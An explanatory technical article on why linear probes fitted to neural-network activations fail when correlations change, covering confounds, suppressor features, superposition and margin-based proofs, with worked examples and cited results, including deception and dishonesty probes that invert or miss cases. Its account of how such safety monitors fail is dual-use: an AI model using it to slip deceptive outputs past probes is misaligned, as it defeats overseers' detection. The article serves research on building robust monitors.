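# Why linear probes fail when correlations change: correlated features, confounds and how to detect them

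## What a linear probe is and what a distribution shift does to it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Fitting the probe does not change the network. Probes take little compute, since they have a few thousand weights compared with a model's billions, and they are often close to perfect on examples like the ones they were fitted to. On other examples, the same probe can do no better than chance or rank cases in reverse. One common reason is that properties that were correlated in the fitting data are not correlated in the new examples.

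### Activations, scores and a short history

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which this vector has 8,192 coordinates.

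The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the products and adds an offset:

score(a) = w · a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A probe with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and an offset of 0.3 gives the activations (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The target is the property the probe is meant to read. If the target is falsehood, a score above zero counts as "false" and one below zero as "true". The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Two inputs whose activations differ only at right angles to w get the same score, even if the inputs are very different.

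The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted one at each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. They also found that the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, an early hint that a probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. Others had fitted such classifiers to word embeddings a year earlier. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, it was a standard tool in language processing and had drawn much criticism. Researchers had also proposed remedies, such as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Belinkov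 remarked that nobody had studied well how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result, and correlation shift is a problem with that composition.

### Three ways to fit the direction

The simplest method subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples, μ₋, from the mean activation of the positive examples, μ₊. The result, w = μ₊ − μ₋, is called the difference-of-means direction. This method requires no optimisation and ignores how activations vary within each class.

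Linear discriminant analysis takes that variation into account: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, and corrects for directions that vary together. Least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the squared gap between score and label, gives the same direction up to scale when there are two classes. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on the size of the weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write out what the penalty does. Along each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes of their variation), the weight equals

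covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

for n examples. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. With a very large penalty the variance stops mattering and the probe points along the covariance with the target, which for two classes is the difference of means again. So the penalty slides the probe from one method to the other.

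Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty of the same kind. If a hyperplane can separate the classes completely and there is no penalty, the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the nearest examples as far from the boundary as possible. Such separation is common because, with more coordinates than examples, some hyperplane will separate practically any labelling, including a random one. Ying and colleagues, for example, had 8,192 coordinates and only about 1,200 statements for most of their truth types. High accuracy on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that a probe will generalize, so researchers report results on held-out examples.

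### Accuracy, AUROC and the worst group

Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the threshold. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. Both depend on the threshold. If all scores rise by the same amount in a new setting, accuracy can fall sharply even though the probe still ranks every positive example above every negative one.

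AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how a probe's scores order the examples. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two false statements score 3 and 2 and two true ones score 2.5 and 1, the false statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value below that is an inversion, meaning the probe tends to rank examples in the reverse of the intended order. Ying and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.95 when they tested probes on the kind of data they had fitted them to. They also fitted a probe to statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person, where a true statement counted as the lie. When they applied that probe to ordinary true and false statements, the AUROC was about 0.28. Flipping the sign of the scores would give about 0.72, but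 knowing to flip it requires labelled data from the new setting.

A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by tool-using agents reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% at a threshold set for 1%.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by each combination of the target and another attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) measured it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A fully trained image network (not just a linear probe) scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average barely reflects this failure because only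 56 of the 4,795 training images are waterbirds on land, so getting all of them wrong would lower average accuracy by little more than one point. Worst-group accuracy can still miss failures in groups that nobody thought to define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

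### What one accuracy figure does not settle

Suppose a probe for falsehood is right on 97% of held-out statements. This accuracy supports the conclusion that falsehood can be decoded from the activations, but only for data like the training data. People also tend to conclude that the probe's direction is the model's direction for falsehood and that the model uses this direction when it answers, but the accuracy doesn't support either conclusion.

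A probe's direction represents the target property only if it picks out the core feature, the part of the activations that changes because the target changes. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) define such a feature as one that changes when we intervene on the concept and let the input change accordingly. A probe can be accurate without isolating this feature. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a part-of-speech probe that actually detects word frequency. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can put weight on other features even when the core feature alone would give 100% accuracy. There may also be more than one direction to find. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fitted a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another.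 They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction, because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe and the model are trained separately. Testing that requires an intervention. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's year of birth in Llama-2-7B, then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved. The unpenalised least-squares probe had the lowest decoding error (0.067, against 0.251 for the best ridge probe), but swapping along its direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. Some of the unpenalised probe's decoding advantage must be overfitting, since they fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts. But they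 found the same pattern in a toy transformer where they could enumerate every input, so there was no sampling noise.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's True/False answer. Deleting shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Deleting the same number of features aligned only with the probe flipped it on 6%, and deleting the same number of random features flipped it on 1%.

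A successful intervention does not prove that a direction represents the target property, because a model can use a feature that is only correlated with that property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took non-factual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word and computed the difference-of-means direction between the two. Adding this direction to the activations for false statements moved LLaMA-2-13B 70% of the way towards treating them as true, although probes fitted to the same text were poor classifiers of truth on several datasets. In the Spanish translations used for the test, truth was strongly correlated with the probability of the text (r = .95), which may explain the effect.

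For someone who wants a detector, it matters a great deal whether the probe's direction represents the property itself or features correlated with it, because that determines how the probe behaves when those correlations change. Whether the model uses the direction may not matter much for this purpose.

### When the correlations change

A confound is another property that goes with the target in the training data and need not do so elsewhere. Take truth as the target and probable wording as the confound, with invented counts for 1,000 statements in training and 1,000 in use:

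| | Training: probable | Training: improbable | Use: probable | Use: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| False | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 |

A probe that responds only to how probable the wording is classifies 900 of the 1,000 training statements correctly, but 100 of the 1,000 statements it is later used on. Its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The probe and the model are unchanged, but the chance that a statement with probable wording is true has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. This is a confounding shift, which *When Prompts Interact* (2026) defines as a difference between training and test in the distribution of the label given the confound. Correlation shift is a broader term that also covers changes in how strongly features correlate with one another.

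Reversals like the one in the table occur in real data. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was .85 for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" but −.63 when "not" was inserted, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Probes they trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did well on some truth datasets and worse than chance on others, especially those where the correlation was negative.

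If a random fifth of the training statements is held out as a test set, it will contain roughly 90, 10, 10 and 90 statements in the four cells, and the confounded probe will again score about 90%. A random split checks whether the probe has overfitted to individual examples, but it reproduces every correlation in the data, so a larger test set only measures the same misleading accuracy more precisely. Held-out accuracy can even favour the wrong probe. A probe that tracks truth with 88% accuracy in all four cells would score slightly below the confounded probe on the test set, 88% against 90%, but far above it in use, 88% against 10%. Sagawa and colleagues note that validation sets are typically split at random in this way, and they deliberately balanced the backgrounds in theirs.

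The training data still contains evidence against the confounded probe. The 100 statements in the two small cells are conflicting examples, where the confound and the target imply opposite labels. The probe gets all of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even before any shift. But researchers can measure this only if they have suspected the confound and labelled it. If the two small cells are empty, no score computed on that data can distinguish the two probes.

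Relying on a confound does no harm as long as the correlation holds, as *Feature salience* (2026) notes about shortcut learning in general. Many shifts leave a probe's signal intact. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe fitted once and then frozen kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models tested, under new vocabulary, new distractor text and new amounts of interference.

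A probe's score can fall for reasons other than a changed correlation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives two: the model's representation may have degraded, or the new data may carry less information about the target. Refitting the probe on the new data helps to tell these explanations apart. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for whether a model's answer is correct transferred badly between tasks, but probes fitted and tested on each task separately still did well. The activations therefore still carried information about correctness, but the relation between the two differed across tasks.

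### Confounds and merely correlated features

A feature that isn't a confound can still cause a probe to make errors under shift. Suppose the core feature for falsehood is higher in long statements than in short ones, whether they are true or false, and a separate direction encodes length. Suppose the dataset also has equally many long statements in both classes, so length doesn't predict the label. A linear discriminant or least-squares probe will still put a negative weight on the length direction, because subtracting the effect of length removes variation in the core feature that is unrelated to the label. If the core feature stops rising with length in deployment, the probe will still subtract for length, and its error will grow as statements get longer.

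The two problems need different remedies. Balancing the classes, the obvious remedy for a confound, doesn't help here because the classes are already balanced on length. The difference of means puts no weight on length in this example, because both classes have the same average length, but it would include the full effect of a confound. Marks and Tegmark accordingly apply the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements.

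## Why a readout of correlated features fails when the correlations change

The equation for the least-squares weights shows why a probe for falsehood can put weight on statement length even when length doesn't predict the label.

### How least squares sets the weights

Measure the features x₁, x₂, … and the target y as deviations from their averages, so that the offset drops out. Least squares minimises the average of (y − w · x)² over the weights w. At the minimum, the error y − w · x has zero covariance with every feature, because otherwise a small change in some weight would reduce it further. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the features (over all examples this time, not within the classes) and c for the list of their covariances with the target. The condition is then Σw = c, so

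w = Σ⁻¹c

Only c involves the target. Σ describes how the features vary with one another, and the weights depend on it just as much. Take two features with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance k, where only the first covaries with the target. Then

w₁ = v₂c₁ / (v₁v₂ − k²) and w₂ = −kc₁ / (v₁v₂ − k²)

The second feature gets zero weight only if k is zero. If k differs between training and use, the weights are wrong in use, even though each feature's covariance with the target is unchanged.

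### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is normally distributed noise, independent of y, with a standard deviation of 2. The probe's inputs are x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, so x₂ alone carries no information about y. The variances are 5 and 4, the covariance is 4, and c is (1, 0), so the formula gives w = (1, −1). The score is x₁ − x₂ = y, and the probe is always right. Logistic regression gives the same direction, because the two classes lie on parallel lines and (1, −1) separates them by the widest margin. A probe that used only x₁ would be right 69% of the time, which is how often x₁ has the same sign as y.

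Now suppose x₂ stops matching the noise in x₁. If it becomes independent noise with the same variance, subtracting it adds noise to the score. The noise variance in the score becomes 4 + 4 = 8, and accuracy falls to 64%, which is worse than ignoring x₂. If x₂ becomes −n, the score is y + 2n and accuracy falls to 60%. More generally, if x₂ has correlation r with the noise in x₁, the noise variance in the score is 8(1 − r), and the fitted probe beats x₁ alone only while r is above 0.5.

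| Correlation r in use | Least squares (1, −1) | Ridge (1, −0.5) | Difference of means (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 100% | 84% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 80% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| 0 | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| −1 | 60% | 63% | 69% |

The difference of means again gives no weight to the uninformative feature, so its accuracy stays at 69% throughout. The ridge column uses a penalty equivalent to adding 4 to each feature's variance, and its accuracy falls between the other two except around r = 0.5, where it is higher than both. Using the difference of means loses 31 points of accuracy when the correlation holds and gains 5 to 9 when the correlation disappears or reverses, so whether this method is the better choice depends on how likely such a change is.

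Some shifts favour the least-squares probe. If the noise becomes five times larger in both features, x₁ − x₂ still equals y, but x₁ alone is right only 54% of the time. The least-squares probe depends on the two features sharing the same noise.

Held-out accuracy is 100% in this example, and so is worst-group accuracy if we divide the training distribution into examples with high and low x₂. There are no conflicting examples because x₂ doesn't favour either label. Refitting on labelled data from the new setting helps. When x₂ = −n, refitting gives the weights (1, 1) and perfect accuracy, so the features still contained the information, but the old probe gave x₂ the wrong sign. When x₂ is independent noise, refitting drops it and accuracy returns to 69%.

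These changes weaken the probe but do not invert it. The gap between the two classes' average scores is proportional to cᵀΣ⁻¹c, which is positive for any invertible covariance matrix. If the class means don't change and both classes have the same scatter around them, the AUROC can't fall below 0.5, however the correlations among features change. The probe inverts only if something else changes, such as a feature's relation to the target. For example, if x₂ becomes n + 2y when the probe is used, the score is −y and every answer is wrong. New correlations among features alone therefore can't easily explain the AUROC of about 0.28 that Ying and colleagues found for their dishonesty probe.

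### Suppressors, filters and patterns

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. It is unrelated to the target, but it shares variation with a feature that is related to the target, here x₁. *Feature salience* describes a causal structure in which the target and the suppressor both influence x₁, and an optimal model has to use the suppressor to remove the shared variation from x₁.

In an experiment from the same paper, image networks learned to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on half the images of each animal. The watermark could act as a suppressor, since a network could use the part over the background to cancel the part over the animal. The networks' AUROC was about 0.89 whether half the test images had watermarks or none did, so suppression, if it occurred, did no harm. Removing a watermark removes both parts together, like shrinking n in both features, so this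 shift probably left nothing to cancel. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the two parts stop matching.

The best-known analysis of suppressors in linear classifiers comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses the same example of x₁ and x₂, with one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, so a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut the wrong tissue.

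Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse. The filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. The activation pattern records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The filter must both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so its weights reflect both. To get the pattern from the filter of a single signal, we multiply by the covariance matrix: a ∝ Σw. In the example, Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly shows that the signal appears only in x₁. For a least-squares probe, Σw equals c, which for two classes points along the difference of means.

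A suppressor can get a larger weight than the feature that carries the signal. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel and 0.04 with the second. Linear discriminant analysis gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Both weights are positive, so neither the size nor the sign of a weight shows whether a feature carries the target. Filter and pattern coincide when the features are uncorrelated, which is rare in real brain recordings.

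*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) shows geometrically why a probe's direction depends on the noise. In its example, the data are y times (1, 0) plus n times (1, 1), where y is the target and n is the noise. A filter that removes the noise must be at right angles to (1, 1), so it points along (1, −1). If the noise instead varied along (1, 2), the filter would have to point along (1, −0.5), although the target affects the features exactly as before. Noise that is equally strong in all directions can't be cancelled, so the best filter then points along the signal. Simulations in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) show the same rotation in the concept directions that researchers extract from image networks.

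If a deception probe has a large weight on a feature for formal tone, that doesn't show that deception makes the model's tone more formal. The weight may only be cancelling the effect of tone on some other feature. Methods that score each feature's importance don't resolve this ambiguity. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a range of popular methods on a two-feature problem of this kind and found that such methods can assign importance to the suppressor, the feature used only for cancelling.

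### When there are more features than dimensions

In the examples so far, each feature had its own coordinate. In a neural network, a common working assumption is that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Apart from the offset, a probe's score is then z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …. To read z₁ alone, w must be perpendicular to every other feature's direction. This is generally impossible under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Some other features will therefore affect the score, and fitting the probe can reduce their effect only where it causes errors in the training data.

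The number of dimensions a linear readout needs depends on how many features are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that it must grow roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas nonlinear methods need it to grow only in proportion. They also show that a feature's direction (its pattern) must be nearly at right angles to the other features' probe directions (their filters), but not necessarily to those features' own directions. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from scaling formulas with the constants left out.

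Overlap between feature directions can also help a probe. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so each makes the other easier to decode. A probe for "Christmas" loses that help on a text about Christmas in July, because the "December" feature is absent.

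### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens to probes when familiar features appear in new combinations. Their smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with two features active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. The probe predicts whether z₁, the strength of feature 1, exceeds 0.5. It is trained on examples where features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 are active, then tested on examples where features 1 and 3 are active.

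Suppose the three directions are 120° apart and, as in their derivation, d₁ is twice as long as the others. To classify the first pair perfectly, the score must not depend on z₂, so w must be at right angles to d₂. In a plane, this fixes the direction completely, and the score (scaled so that z₁ has weight 1) is

z₁ − ½z₃, with a threshold of 0.5

The term −½z₃ causes no errors in training. Features 1 and 3 are never active together in the training data, and when features 2 and 3 are active the score is at most zero, so the probe correctly predicts a negative. But if z₁ and z₃ are both 0.8, the score is 0.4 and the probe misses a positive case. Their formula gives an accuracy of 75% on the new pair at these angles. All the errors are missed positives, so the probe misses half of the positive cases, and a monitor would let them through with no increase in false alarms.

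The activations still contain enough information to recover the feature strengths. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, one for each pair of features. An activation's sector identifies the active pair, and solving two equations then gives the two strengths, here both 0.8. No single linear score can do this, because the equations differ between sectors.

Per-sample sparse inference extends this idea to many dimensions. For each activation separately, an algorithm looks for a few features whose sum reproduces it, by minimising

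½‖a − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where D, the dictionary, lists the feature directions, and the penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero. The method does not rely on which features occurred together in training, so a new combination is no harder than an old one, provided the dictionary is right.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with 50 to 10,000 synthetic features in random directions. Sparse inference with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of features, regardless of the number of features. With a dictionary learned from data, it reached 92% in tests with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe in larger tests. In another experiment, with 100 features, 10 active at once, and 47 dimensions, sparse inference reached 88% and the probe 68%.

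Overlapping directions may not explain all of the probe's loss in these larger tests. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in training and from the second half in testing. Features from the second half therefore appeared in training only when feature 1 was off. Their presence predicted the negative label, so they were confounds as well as a source of interference. In the three-feature case, the geometry alone forces the error, because the first training pair already determines the probe's direction.

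Sparse autoencoders also did badly on new combinations. They learn a dictionary together with an encoder that estimates the feature strengths in a single pass. In the three-feature case, an autoencoder with a larger encoder reconstructed the training pairs almost perfectly but treated the new pair as if it were one of the old ones. It's unclear whether the dictionary or the encoder is mainly at fault. In their full paper, Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary, because replacing the encoder with per-sample inference, which solves a separate problem for each activation, barely helped. With 5,000 features, the learned directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, however, they blame the encoder and report that the same replacement helps substantially. Linear probes use neither part, so the result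 for them doesn't depend on the answer.

Whether probes on language models fail in this way is still an open question. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested their methods on two language models, but only on held-out text from the same datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% over eight classification tasks, compared with 95.8% for sparse inference with a learned dictionary and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. If overlapping features lowered the linear probe's score here, they lowered it very little.

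The synthetic data are also simpler than real activations, because they are exact sums without noise and the strengths of active features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In language models, according to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, a few features are much stronger than the rest, which favours a different kind of decoder that repeatedly finds the strongest feature and subtracts it. *Beyond Decodability* provides some evidence from trained vision models, where features that a linear probe could decode often failed to generalize to new combinations. But those models failed because they hadn't learned to represent combinations as sums of their parts, whereas in the synthetic experiments the sums are exact and the probe still fails. Testing for the synthetic kind of failure in a language model would require text with known combinations of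 concepts withheld from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that provides this.

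## How a confound gets into the fitted direction

Unlike a suppressor, a confound predicts the label in the training data, so a probe uses it when nothing better is available. Probes also use confounds when the core feature is available, and even when the core feature alone would classify every training example correctly. This can happen because the core feature is noisy, the confound widens the margin between the classes, or the confound has a large variance.

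### When the core feature is noisy

Let the target y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let a be another attribute, also +1 or −1, whose correlation with y is r, so that a equals y in a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the examples. The probe has two features:

xc = y + noise with standard deviation s (the core feature)

xs = a + noise with standard deviation t (the confound)

The two noises are independent of each other and of everything else. The features have variances 1 + s² and 1 + t² and covariance r, and their covariances with the target are 1 and r. Putting these into w = Σ⁻¹c gives

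weight on xc = (1 + t² − r²) / D

weight on xs = r s² / D

where D = (1 + s²)(1 + t²) − r². The weight on the confound is zero only if r = 0 or s = 0. Any noise in the core feature, together with any correlation between the confound and the label, brings the confound in.

When s = 1, t = 0.2 and r = 0.9, D is 1.27 and the weights are 0.18 on the core feature and 0.71 on the confound. The table gives the accuracy of this probe and three others when only the correlation between a and y changes.

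| Correlation r in use | Core feature only | Least squares | Difference of means | Difference of means, confound × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 84% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 84% | 51% | 75% | 50% |
| −0.9 | 84% | 6% | 56% | 5% |

The least-squares probe is right on nearly every example where a equals y and on about 1% of those where they differ, so its accuracy is close to the share of examples where they agree. At r = −0.9 its AUROC is about 0.09. The ranking can invert like this because the confound's mean in each class has changed sign.

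In this example, the wrong probe scores 11 points higher on held-out data, but the two probes can also score about the same. If the core feature is less noisy, with s = 0.5, it is right 97.7% of the time by itself. Least squares still gives the two features about equal weight, and the resulting probe scores 97.6% on held-out data, 76% at r = 0 and 54% at r = −0.9. The confound adds no held-out accuracy here, but it still gets weight because least squares minimises squared error, not the number of mistakes, and averaging the two features brings most scores closer to +1 or −1.

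The difference of means has the direction (1, r), here (1, 0.9), because the confound's class means differ by 0.9 times as much as the core feature's. It does much better than least squares after the shift because it ignores how noisy each feature is, and so doesn't favour the cleaner one. But this advantage depends on the features' units. Multiplying the confound by 5, noise included, moves its class means five times as far apart and changes the direction to (1, 4.5). Since the feature itself is also five times larger, its influence on the score grows 25-fold, and the difference-of-means probe does as badly as least squares, or slightly worse. Least squares divides its weight on the confound by 5 and makes the same predictions as before.

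Unlike noise in the core features, mislabelled examples don't by themselves push a probe fitted by least squares without a penalty towards a confound, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the confound. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study labels that are a linear function of the core features plus random noise. To measure reliance on the confound, they swap an example's core features for those of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance left must come through the confound. They prove that for least squares without a penalty this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, however strongly the confound correlates with the core features.

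A ridge penalty has the same effect as blurring the core feature. If the penalty adds k to the variance of each feature, the numerator of the confound's weight changes from r s² to r(s² + k), so the confound gets some weight even when the core feature is perfectly clean. With s = 0, t = 0.2, r = 0.9 and k = 0.25, the confound's weight is 0.47 times the core feature's, compared with zero without the penalty.

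Bombari and Mondelli derive a general formula for this effect when the number of examples is proportional to the number of features. They also prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on data from the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the confound is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on a random held-out set therefore tends to select one that makes the probe rely on the confound, because the confound improves predictions on that set. They also show that if the output and the label both have variance 1 and the reliance is C, the mean squared error on examples with unrelated core features and confounds is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.4 when C is 0.6.

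### When the core feature separates the classes

Now suppose the core feature alone classifies every training example correctly. As the penalty goes to zero, logistic regression converges to the separator with the widest margin, which may still use the confound.

Four training points, each written as (core feature, confound), are enough to show this. The positive examples are (1, 2) and (4, −2), and the negative examples are the same points with their signs flipped, (−1, −2) and (−4, 2). A probe that reads only the core feature classifies all four correctly, and its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, is 1. If its direction tilts towards the confound by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the nearest positive example, (1, 2), loses 0.005 of its distance because the probe reads slightly less of the core feature, but gains 0.2 from the confound. The example (4, −2) gets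 closer to the boundary, from 4 to about 3.8, but is still farther away than (1, 2). Tilting further keeps widening the margin until the direction is (0.8, 0.6), where all four examples lie at a distance of 2.

That probe classifies every training example correctly, with twice the margin of the core-only probe. But it gives a new positive example at (1, −2) a score of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and so misclassifies it as negative. The only conflicting examples in the training data were easy ones, whose core feature was far from the boundary.

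Kumar and colleagues prove the general version, their Lemma 3.1. It makes these assumptions:

- The activations split into two separate blocks of coordinates, one for the core features and one for the others, and the network stays fixed.
- The core block alone separates the two classes perfectly.
- Take the widest-margin probe that uses only the core block, and look at the training examples nearest to its boundary. On those examples, some linear function of the other block also separates the classes.
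- The data are centred, so the probe needs no offset.

The lemma then states that the widest-margin probe on all the coordinates gives the other block a weight that isn't zero.

The proof uses the same tilt as the example. It multiplies the weights of the core-only probe by a number α slightly below 1 and adds weights on the other block to keep the total length the same. The examples nearest the boundary lose distance from it in proportion to 1 − α and gain distance in proportion to √(1 − α²). When α is close to 1, the square root is much larger than 1 − α, so the gain exceeds the loss. All the other examples start further away, so a small enough tilt can't bring any of them as close as the original margin. A probe that uses the confound therefore has a wider margin than the best probe that doesn't.

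The lemma's assumptions make the probe's task easier than it usually is. Real activations seldom keep the core feature and the confound in separate coordinates, and the core feature seldom separates the classes perfectly. The confound also needs to predict the label only on the few examples nearest the boundary. But the lemma doesn't establish how large the confound's weight is, and the weight could be too small to do harm.

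Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, bound the size of the weight in a more restricted setting. Their confound takes the values +1 and −1 and is independent of the core features within each class. They compare two core-only separators, each with the smallest weights that give its examples a score of at least 1 on the correct side. One has to handle all the training examples and the other only the conflicting ones. If ρ is the length of the second weight vector divided by the length of the first, the confound's weight in the widest-margin probe lies between

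1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1

If the conflicting examples are so few and easy that ρ = 0.04, the confound's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the confound then changes a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. If ρ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

The reasoning behind the bounds is that a probe can fit the data in two ways. It can separate all the examples with the core features, which takes large weights if some examples are hard, or it can use the confound for the majority and the core features only for the minority that conflicts with it. In random features of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the required weights grow with the number of examples. Fitting only a small minority with the core features therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the full set, which favors using the confound.

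Using the confound doesn't widen the margin if the conflicting examples are as hard as the rest. If we add (1, −2) and (−1, 2) to the four points above, the widest-margin probe uses only the core feature, because any tilt now brings one of the nearest examples closer to the boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a single core feature, their condition on the nearest examples is necessary as well as sufficient, so the probe doesn't use the confound if the confound can't separate those examples.

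But this describes the probe at the end of training, which gradient descent may take a very long time to reach. Nagarajan and colleagues show this with data in which the core feature equals y exactly and the confound agrees with y with probability p. At the start, all the examples have about the same loss, so the first steps follow the difference of means and give the confound a weight proportional to 2p − 1. By the time the probe separates the classes, the gradients are small, and the confound's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so halving that share requires squaring the training time. Linear probes can avoid this delay because standard solvers can minimise a penalised loss within seconds or minutes. But stopping early, which people often do to prevent overfitting, leaves more of the confound in the direction.

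### When the confound has a large variance

The confound's scale affected the difference of means but not least squares without a penalty. It also affects most probes used in practice, which are logistic regressions with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive how scale affects these probes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

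Rotate the activations to their principal axes, the uncorrelated directions from the first section. Let λₖ be the variance along axis k, which is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and wₖ the probe's weight along that axis. Now rescale each axis to variance 1. To leave the scores unchanged, the weight on the rescaled axis has to be vₖ = √λₖ wₖ, which measures how much the axis contributes to the spread of the scores. The squared length of the original weights is then

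‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

The penalty on each direction's contribution is divided by its eigenvalue, so a direction with variance 100 incurs a hundredth of the penalty that a direction with variance 1 does for the same contribution to the score. The widest-margin separator minimises the same expression, so if the data are separable, the preference for high-variance directions remains even as the penalty shrinks to zero.

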